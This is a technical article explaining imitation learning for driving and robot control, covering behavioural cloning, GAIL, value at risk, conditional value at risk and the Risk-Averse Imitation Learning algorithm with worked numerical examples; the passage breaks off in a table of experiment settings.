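# Risk-averse imitation learning, compared with reward-augmented and safety-constrained policy learning

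## Imitation learning and how it can go wrong

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to perform a task from recordings of someone doing it. A person drives a car or guides a robot arm, the recording pairs each situation with the action the person took, and an algorithm fits a decision rule that acts similarly. The method suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots and vehicles, gives the example of judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

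Imitation learning can go wrong because nobody has specified what counts as a bad outcome. A policy can match the demonstrator well on average and still crash occasionally, and a policy trained on a demonstrator who takes dangerous risks learns to take them too. Risk-averse imitation learning, reward augmentation and safety constraints are three ways to prevent these failures, and each adds something different to the basic imitation problem.

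### States, actions and costs on a motorway

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained driving policies on a public dataset of motorway traffic in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*. The dataset covers two Californian motorways, with 45 minutes of driving from each, recorded at ten frames per second. In their set-up, a *state* is a list of 51 numbers that describe one moment, including the car's speed, its distance from the lane markings, the distance and relative speed of the nearest vehicle in each of 20 directions, and flags for a collision, for leaving the road and for reversing. An *action* is a choice of acceleration and turn rate. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from driving under one policy, so ten seconds of driving gives a trajectory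 of a hundred states and actions.

A *cost* $c(s,a)$ is a number that measures how bad a step is. Hard braking might cost 1 and a collision 1,000. The cost of a trajectory is the sum over its steps, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below one that makes later steps count for less, and the expected cost of a policy is the average over the trajectories it produces:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

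Many papers use rewards, which are negative costs. When the cost function is available, reinforcement learning can search for a policy with low expected cost by trial and error. In imitation learning, the learner has no cost function, only the trajectories of an *expert*. The expert need not be skilled, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows it to be any policy.

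### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, treats the expert's recordings as a set of labelled examples, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

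where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs. This needs no simulator and no further contact with the expert. It also works well over short stretches: in the motorway experiments, cloned policies predicted the next two seconds or so better than the alternatives did.

A driving policy cloned from recordings of human drivers can drift out of its lane. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car halfway over the edge line. When the policy steers slightly wrong, it reaches a state with few examples, predicts worse there, and moves further out. The training loss does not detect this drift because it measures errors only in states that the expert visited. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a driving-simulator study, therefore treats a low loss on held-out recordings as necessary but insufficient evidence that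 a policy can drive.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost that a cloned policy's errors can cause. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's states, a run lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance that the policy departs from the expert at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. After a departure, each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$, might carry the maximum cost, so the extra cost is at most $T^2\epsilon$. With one error in 10,000 steps, the bound is 1 for a run of 100 steps and 100 for 1,000 steps. In some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

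The same paper includes a test in a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Adding more laps of human driving did not help the cloned policy, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. In the paper's proposed method, DAgger, the current policy drives, a human labels each state it reached with the right action, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off. However, DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, so it can't be used with only a fixed set of recordings.

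How badly errors must compound is still an open theoretical question. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert. Foster and colleagues then showed that if the expert is deterministic and the policy, as is common, uses the same parameters at every time step, cloning with the log loss above needs a number of demonstrations that grows only linearly with the length of the run. If the total cost of a run also has a fixed bound, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the length.

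This guarantee is useful for discrete choices, such as which button to press, but carries over poorly to continuous ones, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that such guarantees require the learner to reproduce the expert's exact actions most of the time, which is unattainable when actions vary continuously. They prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The result applies to any algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone and outputs a smooth, simple policy. Executing several planned actions in a row (action chunking) can avoid this growth, as can demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states. But chunking is not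 a general solution. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors after they entered such a system and found that states in which the error reliably dies out are uncommon.

### Inferring the cost

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a detour. It first infers a cost function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, and then runs reinforcement learning on that cost. A cost function covers every state, including those the expert never visited, so a car that has drifted towards the edge still receives a signal to return. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from this version:

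$$\max_{c}\;\Big(\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The maximisation selects a cost function under which the expert has a low cost and even the best other policy has a high cost. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's choices are, and including it favours the most random policy among those with equal cost. Many of these methods are slow because they run a full round of reinforcement learning for each candidate cost function.

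### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's own method, GAIL, skips the separate cost function and trains the policy against a classifier:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D)\big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log D\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The classifier $D$, or *discriminator*, outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The term $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]$ is highest when $D$ is near 1 on the learner's pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]$ is highest when $D$ is near 0 on the expert's. Maximising their sum is ordinary classifier training. The policy has no influence on the expert's term. What it can lower is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]$, so $\log D(s,a)$ serves as its cost: close to zero for a pair that is plainly the learner's, strongly negative for one that resembles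 the expert's. The entropy term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the policy from becoming deterministic too early, though Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their tasks. Training alternates between running the policy, updating the discriminator, and taking a small reinforcement learning step. (Some papers, including that of Kuefler and colleagues, swap the labels, so that 1 stands for the expert.)

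To see what this achieves, define the *occupancy measure* of a policy as how often, with discounting, it visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t=s \text{ and } a_t=a).$$

The expected cost of a policy $\pi$ with occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under every cost function, including the unknown one that the expert cared about. This makes matching occupancy measures an attractive goal when the cost function is not given.

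GAIL pursues exactly this goal. Fix the policy and consider one pair $(s,a)$. The best discriminator value there maximises $\rho_\pi \log D + \rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)},$$

which is one half wherever learner and expert visit the pair equally often. Put $D^*$ back into the objective and the two logarithmic terms become, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, a distance-like quantity that is zero only when they are equal. Entropy aside, then, the policy that minimises the GAIL objective is the one whose occupancy measure lies closest to the expert's.

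Ho and Ermon also proved that inverse reinforcement learning does the same thing. If the cost function is unrestricted, the maximisation can assign an arbitrarily high cost to any state-action pair that the learner visits more often than the expert does, so the learner can avoid this only by matching the expert's visit frequencies exactly. Exact matching is a poor target with a finite dataset because it forbids every pair absent from the recordings. A discriminator that generalises between similar pairs relaxes this requirement. However, it does not yield a usable account of what the expert wanted, which is why the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

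The experiments favoured GAIL over cloning, with exceptions. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. In motorway driving, Kuefler and colleagues found that GAIL policies had fewer collisions and spent much less time off the road than cloned policies of similar design. GAIL probably does better because it runs the policy in a simulator during training, so the policy also learns from its own mistakes. This takes about as much simulated experience as training the expert by reinforcement learning would.

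### Three sources of danger

The first problem is that the expert may behave badly. None of the objectives above distinguishes good actions from bad ones. If the recorded drivers tailgate on one trip in ten, a policy with the same occupancy measure tailgates just as much, and better data or optimisation only makes the copy more faithful. Demonstrations may also be worst in the situations that matter most. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study at the self-driving company Waymo, notes that human driving data from unusual or dangerous situations can be both scarce and sub-optimal.

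Even with a faultless expert, a learner can drift, meaning that small errors carry it into states that no demonstration covers. Large datasets have not solved this problem for driving. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were too few for plain cloning, so they added artificial disturbances to the expert's driving and penalized undesirable events. *LaWanle* (2026) cites simulated tests in which two well-known driving models, UniAD and VAD, faced a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle and collided in 89% and 93% of runs, respectively. GAIL suffers less from drift, but only in situations that its simulator produces.

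A low average cost can also hide rare disasters. A crash that costs 1,000 and happens once in 1,000 runs adds only 1 to the average, which is easy to miss in a noisy evaluation. Lu and colleagues sorted San Francisco driving scenes by how likely a collision was, and both cloning and a variant of GAIL did substantially worse in the hardest scenes. Adding a simple reward for keeping clear of other vehicles and the road edge cut failures in those scenes by over 38% compared with imitation alone.

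Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) examined the spread of outcomes in *RAIL*. On the simulated humanoid, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost of −4,591 for the expert and −1,299 for GAIL, where lower is better. GAIL's worst tenth was worse than the expert's on four of five tasks and better on the fifth, a walking task. Each worst tenth is only five of 50 runs, so the sizes of these gaps are rough.

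Matching the expert's occupancy measure perfectly reproduces the expert's full distribution of outcomes, including the rate of disasters, if both expert and learner choose actions from the current state alone. This is because two such memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure act identically in every state they reach. Human experts, however, also act on what they remember. Suppose a driver passes two junctions on every trip and pulls out through a tight gap, at a cost of 1, at exactly one of them, picked at random. Every trip then has a total cost of 1. A memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure takes the tight gap half the time at each junction, independently, so its average cost is also 1, but a quarter of its trips have a cost of 2. More generally, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that matching occupancy measures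 guarantees the same expected return but not the same distribution of returns.

### Three responses, and one overloaded abbreviation

A risk term adds a measure of the worst outcomes to the imitation objective, typically the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $q$ of trajectories. A penalty adds a hand-written cost, with a fixed weight, for acts such as leaving the road. A limit keeps the safety cost separate from the imitation objective and requires its expected total to stay below a threshold.

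The literature uses the abbreviation RAIL for more than one of the methods compared here. Santara and colleagues introduced it for Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, which adds a risk term to GAIL. Two years later, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) used it in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* for Reward Augmented Imitation Learning, a penalty method for simulated traffic, and cited the earlier name with a "cf." At least two unrelated methods share the abbreviation: the one in *Randomized Adversarial Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) and the reachability-based safety filter in *RAIL* (2024). From here on, RAIL means only Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, and reward-augmented imitation learning is written out in full.

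## Measuring the worst outcomes

A risk term requires a single number for how bad the worst trajectories are. The two usual measures, value at risk and conditional value at risk, come from finance, where they measure the losses a portfolio might suffer.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Suppose that ten runs of a policy cost 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 8 and 24. The mean is 5, which gives little hint of the run that cost 24. To describe the bad end of the list, choose a fraction $q$, say a fifth. The *value at risk* (VaR) is the lowest threshold that no more than a fraction $q$ of trajectories exceed. With $C$ for the total cost of a trajectory,

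$$\mathrm{VaR}_q(C) = \min\{z : P(C \le z) \ge 1-q\}.$$

Eight of the ten runs have a cost of 4 or less, so the VaR for the worst fifth is 4. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $q$ of runs. The worst two runs have costs of 8 and 24, so the CVaR for the worst fifth is 16. With $q=1$ the CVaR is the mean cost of all the runs, and with $q=0.1$ it is the cost of the single worst run.

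Computed this way, CVaR takes two steps: find the threshold, then average the costs beyond it. That is awkward during training, because the threshold moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, combined the two steps in one minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

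Here $(x)_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the expectation is the average amount by which costs exceed $\nu$. For the ten runs and $q=0.2$, several values of $\nu$ give:

| $\nu$ | Average excess over $\nu$ | $\nu + 5 \times$ excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 17.0 |
| 24 | 0.0 | 24.0 |

The minimum is 16, which is the CVaR. Raising $\nu$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount times $P(C>\nu)/q$. The function therefore falls as long as more than a fraction $q$ of runs have $C>\nu$, and rises once fewer do. In the example, exactly a fifth of runs have $C>\nu$ for any $\nu$ from 4 up to just below 8, so the function is flat there, and the VaR is 4, the lower end of the flat stretch. An algorithm can search for a policy with low CVaR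 by minimising the function over the policy and $\nu$ together, which also finds the VaR.

The worst fraction may not be a whole number of runs. For $q=0.25$ it is 2.5 runs, so the formula counts half of the run that cost 4 and gives $(24+8+2)/2.5 = 13.6$. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist state in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* that, in general, CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. A common shortcut averages all costs at or above the VaR. *RAIL* presents this as equal to the formula, which is correct for continuous distributions. For the ten runs and $q=0.2$, however, the shortcut averages 4, 8 and 24 and gives 12 instead of 16.

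### Why CVaR and not variance or VaR

Variance treats unusually low costs the same as unusually high ones. If the ten costs are reflected about their mean, so that a run that cost $x$ now costs $10-x$, the mean is still 5 and the variance still 43.8, but the outlier becomes an unusually good run with a cost of −14. The CVaR for the worst fifth drops from 16 to 9. Variance would be good enough if costs were normally distributed, because CVaR would then be the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 1.75 for the worst tenth), but rare crashes make the distribution non-normal.

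VaR depends only on the bad side of the distribution, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. If the worst run had cost 2,400 instead of 24, the VaR would still be 4, while the CVaR would rise to 1,204. Minimising VaR therefore doesn't reward an algorithm for making a catastrophe less severe. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give this as their reason for not optimising a single VaR. Minimising CVaR also limits VaR, because VaR can never be larger than CVaR.

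The VaR of a total cost can also exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose a trip has two independent stretches, each with a 4% chance of an accident that costs 100. With $q=0.05$, the VaR of each stretch is 0, because accidents happen in fewer than 5% of cases. Checking the VaR of each stretch separately would therefore reveal no risk. But the chance of at least one accident on the whole trip is 7.8%, so the VaR of the trip is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each stretch and about 103 for the trip, which is less than the sum of 160. A risk measure is called *coherent* if the risk of the whole never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts, and if it meets a few other conditions. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that VaR is not coherent in general, and that some definitions of CVaR also lose coherence when the loss distribution has jumps. The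 distribution from any finite list of runs has jumps, so the treatment of partial runs matters.

CVaR is also the highest mean cost an adversary can produce by changing the trajectories' probabilities, if it may multiply each one by up to $1/q$ and they must still sum to one. In the example each run has probability 0.1, so with $q=0.2$ the adversary can raise that to 0.5. The mean is highest when the runs with costs 24 and 8 each have probability 0.5, which gives 16. CVaR therefore gives some protection against wrong probability estimates. If every trajectory is at most five times as likely as assumed, the true mean cost cannot exceed the CVaR for the worst fifth. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) bases its algorithm on this adversarial interpretation.

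### Two conventions for α

Most papers write $\alpha$ for the risk level, but its meaning varies. In *RAIL*, $\alpha$ is a confidence level, so $\alpha=0.9$ refers to the worst tenth of trajectories and $q=1-\alpha$. For Lacotte and colleagues, $\alpha$ is the tail fraction, so $\alpha=0.3$ refers to the worst 30% and $q=\alpha$. Confusing the two can remove the risk aversion almost entirely. For the ten runs, $\alpha=0.9$ gives a CVaR of 24 under the first convention and 5.4 under the second, barely above the mean. The factor in front of the expectation always equals $1/q$, so it shows which convention a paper uses.

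Luo and Delage, and Lazzati and Metelli, also set $q=\alpha$, but they measure returns instead of costs, so the worst outcomes lie in the lower tail and a higher CVaR is better. Changing the sign converts one measure to the other, so a CVaR of −16 for returns is a CVaR of 16 for costs.

### Matching the average leaves the tail open

Matching the expert's occupancy measure, as GAIL aims to do, determines the mean cost but not the CVaR. In the two-junction example, the driver chose at random where to take the risk. The CVaR can also remain undetermined when the randomness comes from the environment and the expert reacts to it, as in a two-step problem that Lazzati and Metelli use in a proof.

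In this problem, the first step has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the policy does. Both outcomes lead to the same second state, where the policy picks an action with a cost of 0 or 1. The expert picks the action with cost 1 if the first cost was 0, and the action with cost 0 if it was 1, so every run has a total cost of 1.

Over many runs, the expert takes each action half the time in the second state. A copy that chooses between the actions there with equal probability, regardless of the first step, has exactly the same occupancy measure. The copy's total is 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half of them and 2 in the remaining quarter. Both policies have a mean total of 1, but the CVaR for the worst quarter of runs is 1 for the expert and 2 for the copy. More training would not help GAIL here, because its discriminator receives one state-action pair at a time, and single pairs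 are not enough to distinguish the two policies.

The gap can be much larger in longer runs. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that any policy with a finite occupancy measure has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. In each state, the counterpart takes each action with the original's average frequency over all visits to that state. Their example has a single state in which one action continues the run and another ends it. Suppose the original policy continues nine times and then stops, each step has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. Every run then has a total cost of 10. The counterpart stops with probability one tenth at every step. Its average cost is also 10, but the average over its worst tenth of runs is about 32. The counterpart can still produce every trajectory that the original produces,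 as Laroche and colleagues also show, but it adds others, and the extra risk comes from those.

If the expert is memoryless too, an exact match does reproduce the tail, but a learner with finite data only gets close. Lacotte and colleagues examine how much room this leaves. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the largest difference in expected cost that any sufficiently smooth cost function can produce between the two occupancy measures. (Smooth here means that the cost changes by no more than the distance between two state-action pairs.) Let $\Delta$ be the largest possible difference between the learner's CVaR and the expert's, over all environments, learner policies and smooth cost functions for which the occupancy measures are within $\delta$ of each other. Their Theorem 3 gives

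$$\Delta \ge \frac{\delta}{q}.$$

For the worst tenth, the gap in the tail can thus be at least ten times the distance between the occupancy measures, and for the worst hundredth at least a hundred times, because the mean spreads an extra cost over all runs, while the CVaR spreads it over only a fraction $q$ of them. If the worst of the ten runs cost 34 instead of 24, the mean would rise by 1 and the CVaR for the worst fifth by 5. The proof first shows that if two distributions over trajectories are within $\delta$ of each other, so are their occupancy measures. It then applies a known result that the CVaRs of two distributions this close can differ by $\delta/q$.

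The theorem describes a worst case, so it does not establish how often such gaps occur in practice. It also gives only a lower bound. In the two-step problem, $\delta$ is zero and the CVaRs still differ by 1, so no multiple of $\delta$ can bound the gap for experts with memory. A guarantee must be based on the distributions of total cost. Lazzati and Metelli show that if these distributions are within $\varepsilon$ in Wasserstein distance, the CVaRs differ by at most $\varepsilon/q$.

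### Why the tail is expensive to learn from

CVaR is harder to optimise than the mean, because most of the data does not contribute. Write $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in trajectory $\tau$. The gradient of the CVaR with respect to the policy's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C(\tau)-\nu)_+\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

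with $\nu$ equal to the VaR. A step against this gradient makes a costly trajectory less probable, in proportion to how far its cost exceeds $\nu$. A trajectory below $\nu$ has a weight of zero. For the ten runs and $\nu=4$, the runs that cost 8 and 24 have weights of 4 and 20, and the other eight have no effect. The smaller the fraction $q$, the more runs the algorithm has to collect for each one it can use.

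Lacotte and colleagues therefore trained on 100 expert trajectories, compared with the 1 to 20 they cite for the original GAIL experiments. They also trained two of the risk-sensitive methods with plain GAIL for 100 iterations before adding the risk term, to keep them from getting stuck in poor local solutions.

Discarding the good runs also means that when the policy happens to do something well, the gradient doesn't reflect it. Greenberg and colleagues named this drawback "blindness to success" in 2022. Luo and Delage point out that the gradient can even vanish when a policy's worst runs all fail in the same way, for example by running out of time. Those runs all have a cost of exactly $\nu$, so every weight is zero and the policy stops improving.

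Earlier remedies work only under certain conditions. One samples risky scenarios more often, which requires control over the environment's randomness. Another mixes the cautious policy with one that ignores risk, which helps mainly if the two would act alike in most states. Return capping lowers any run's return that exceeds the VaR to the VaR, then divides the capped total among the steps. This lets all runs contribute, but the method needs the VaR of the best policy, which is usually unknown.

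### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage start from the fact that CVaR is an average of VaRs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathrm{VaR}_\beta\, d\beta.$$

In the example, $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$ is 24 for $\beta$ below 0.1 and 8 for $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2, and the average is again 16. Their objective, written for costs, combines the two expressions with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

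$$\min_\pi\;(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,q]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta\big].$$

The expectation averages over levels $\beta$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $q$. Because both terms are equal, $\omega$ affects how the algorithm estimates the gradient but not which policy is best. VaR has an advantage in this estimation because it is a quantile of the cost distribution, and quantiles obey a step-by-step recursion, so an algorithm can learn from each step without waiting for the total cost.

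A neural network predicts the quantiles of the remaining cost in each state. After every step, the algorithm adds the cost of that step to a random quantile of the remaining cost from the next state, and compares the sum with its prediction. In the simplest version, an action at level $\beta=0.1$ scores $+0.1$ if the outcome is at least as good as predicted and $-0.9$ if it is worse, so good runs count, but less than bad ones. The level also changes during a run. If the first steps went better than predicted, the rest can go worse and still meet the original target, so the algorithm moves to a more pessimistic quantile.

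Luo and Delage tested the method on three simulated tasks with known rewards and no imitation, using 20 trajectories per update and ten random seeds. In a maze, the shortest route crosses a cell whose reward has the same mean as any other step but a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy there because its worst early runs were all alike. Return capping, which was given the correct VaR in advance, earned high returns but did not settle on the safe detour with every seed. The new method quickly settled on the detour with every seed. In a moon-landing task with a noisy bonus on the right half of the ground, the new method was the only one that learned to land on the left almost every time. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, the plain gradient slowly learned to avoid the noisy region, while the new method avoided it and also earned high returns.

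These conditions are favourable because the tasks were designed to have an obvious safe choice. Luo and Delage left out two locomotion tasks used in earlier work because policies could earn high returns there by wandering near the starting point, which made caution hard to recognise. It is not known whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy. Reducing $\omega$ to zero during training avoids this problem, because the updates then follow the plain CVaR gradient and have its usual convergence properties.

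## The Risk-Averse Imitation Learning algorithm

Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL) is GAIL plus a term for the CVaR of the learner's trajectories. Santara and colleagues developed it at Intel Labs in India in response to a problem they describe in *RAIL*. They compared the costs of 250 runs by experts and GAIL policies on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. On both robots, GAIL had the heavier tail, with more very high-cost runs. Such runs can mean catastrophic failure, so they judged GAIL unreliable for work such as surgery or driving. They wanted to make the worst runs less bad, regardless of the expert's attitude to risk, while keeping GAIL's average performance.

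### The objective

GAIL's discriminator $D$ already supplies a cost for every state-action pair. RAIL adds these costs up over a trajectory $\tau$ of length $L$:

$$R_D(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\, c\big(D(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Here $c$ can be any increasing function. The natural choice is $\log D$, GAIL's own cost, and Lacotte and colleagues use it when they write out RAIL's objective. The full objective is

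$$\min_{\pi,\nu}\max_{D}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)] + \lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R_D(\tau)-\nu)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The first three terms are GAIL's objective, and the expression in braces is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for the CVaR of $R_D$. The formula covers only the learner's runs, so the spread of the expert's own costs does not affect it.

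The constant $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ determines how much the worst runs count. With $c=\log D$, the policy minimises its mean cost plus $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ times its CVaR. An ordinary run has a weight of 1, and a run in the worst fraction $q$ has a weight of $1+\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}/q$. Santara and colleagues set $q$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the task, which gives the worst runs weights of 3.5, 6 and 8.5 respectively. At 8.5, the worst tenth of runs has almost as much total weight as the other nine tenths.

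They also note that RAIL reduces to GAIL when the "worst fraction" covers all runs, which is nearly right. With $q=1$ the CVaR is the mean, so the learner's term is weighted $1+\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ times as much as the expert's. This changes the discriminator's optimal output, but the best policy, ignoring the entropy term, is still the one that matches the expert's occupancy measure.

### The three updates

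In each iteration, the algorithm runs the current policy, computes $R_D$ for every trajectory, and updates the discriminator, the policy and the threshold $\nu$ in turn.

The discriminator, with parameters $w$, takes a step up the gradient of the objective. Besides GAIL's usual gradient, this includes $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ times the gradient of the CVaR term, which should be

$$\nabla_w \mathrm{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R_D(\tau)\ge\nu\}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\,\nabla_w c\big(D_w(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

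The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for runs at or beyond the threshold and 0 for all others. The discriminator's training therefore gives extra weight to distinguishing the learner's least expert-like runs from the expert's.

The algorithm updates the policy by taking a step down the policy's gradient. The CVaR part of this gradient is the formula from the previous section, with $R_D$ in place of the true cost. The step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), as Ho and Ermon did. TRPO limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones, because noisy gradient estimates could otherwise destabilise training.

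For the threshold, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\nu = 1 - \frac{1}{q}\,P\big(R_D(\tau)\ge\nu\big).$$

When $q=0.1$ and a fifth of the runs reach $\nu$, the gradient is $1-2=-1$, so a step against it raises $\nu$. If no run reaches $\nu$, the gradient is 1 and the step lowers $\nu$. With repeated steps, $\nu$ settles at the VaR.

Two details of the training procedure are doubtful. One is the discriminator's gradient, because the appendix of *RAIL* prints a different formula:

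$$\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{1-\gamma^{L}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{1}\{R_D(\tau)\ge\nu\}\,\nabla_D c(D)\Big].$$

The derivation differentiates the sum over steps as if $c$ had the same value at every step. The sum then reduces to $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{L-1}$, which depends only on the length of the run. The correct formula computes a separate contribution for each state-action pair, so it can raise the cost of a single step that looked wrong without changing the others. Lacotte and colleagues pointed out the error and corrected it in their own implementation of RAIL. The error may never have affected the original experiments. Santara and Naik's released code uses Theano, a library that can compute gradients automatically from the objective, so a mistake in a hand derivation need not have entered the program.

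The other doubt is whether $\nu$ moves fast enough. Its learning rate is 0.01, so with $q=0.1$ one update can lower it by at most 0.01 and raise it by at most 0.09. Suppose $c=\log D$ and the discriminator outputs $D=\tfrac12$ everywhere. Each step then has a cost of about −0.69, and with $\gamma=0.99$ a long run has a total cost of about −69. If $\nu$ started at zero, it would need almost 7,000 updates to reach that value, but training lasted between 200 and 1,500 iterations. Until it did, no run would exceed $\nu$ and the CVaR term would have no effect on the policy. If the costs were positive instead and $\nu$ started below all of them, every run would exceed it, and the term would just penalize the mean cost, scaled up tenfold. The paper gives neither $c$ nor the starting value of $\nu$, so it is unclear for how much of the training the term acted on the worst tenth of runs.

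### Unlike the expert, or harmful?

During training, a run counts as "bad" if the discriminator can easily distinguish it from the expert's. The cost therefore measures how much a run differs from the expert's, regardless of harm. A learner has a high cost if it finds a safer route than the expert's and a low cost if it copies the expert's dangerous overtaking.

For example, suppose each run consists of a single decision, and the expert brakes hard in one run in ten and gently in the other nine. The best GAIL policy matches these frequencies. If we add the CVaR term for the worst tenth of runs, with $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}=0.5$ and $c=\log D$, and leave out the entropy term, the best policy brakes hard in only about one run in twenty.

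If the policy braked hard as often as the expert, the discriminator could give hard braking a slightly higher cost than gentle braking. The worst tenth of runs would then all be hard-braking runs, each with six times the normal weight. Braking hard less often limits how much the discriminator can increase the objective this way. In this example, RAIL avoids hard braking because the expert rarely does it, whether it is a reckless habit or an emergency stop that prevents a crash.

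So we can expect RAIL to reduce harm only where rare and unfamiliar behaviour tends to be harmful. That is plausible for the robots in the experiments, because their experts mostly run well and a robot that has fallen over looks nothing like them. It is much less plausible for a demonstrator who takes the same risks every day.

### The experiments

Santara and colleagues compared RAIL with GAIL on five MuJoCo physics simulation tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments with built-in reward functions. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other four, a robot has to move forward. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah and Walker have two, and Humanoid has a full body.

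| Task | Numbers in a state | Numbers in an action | Expert trajectories | Training iterations | $\lambda_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 11 | 2 | 18 | 200 | 0.25 |
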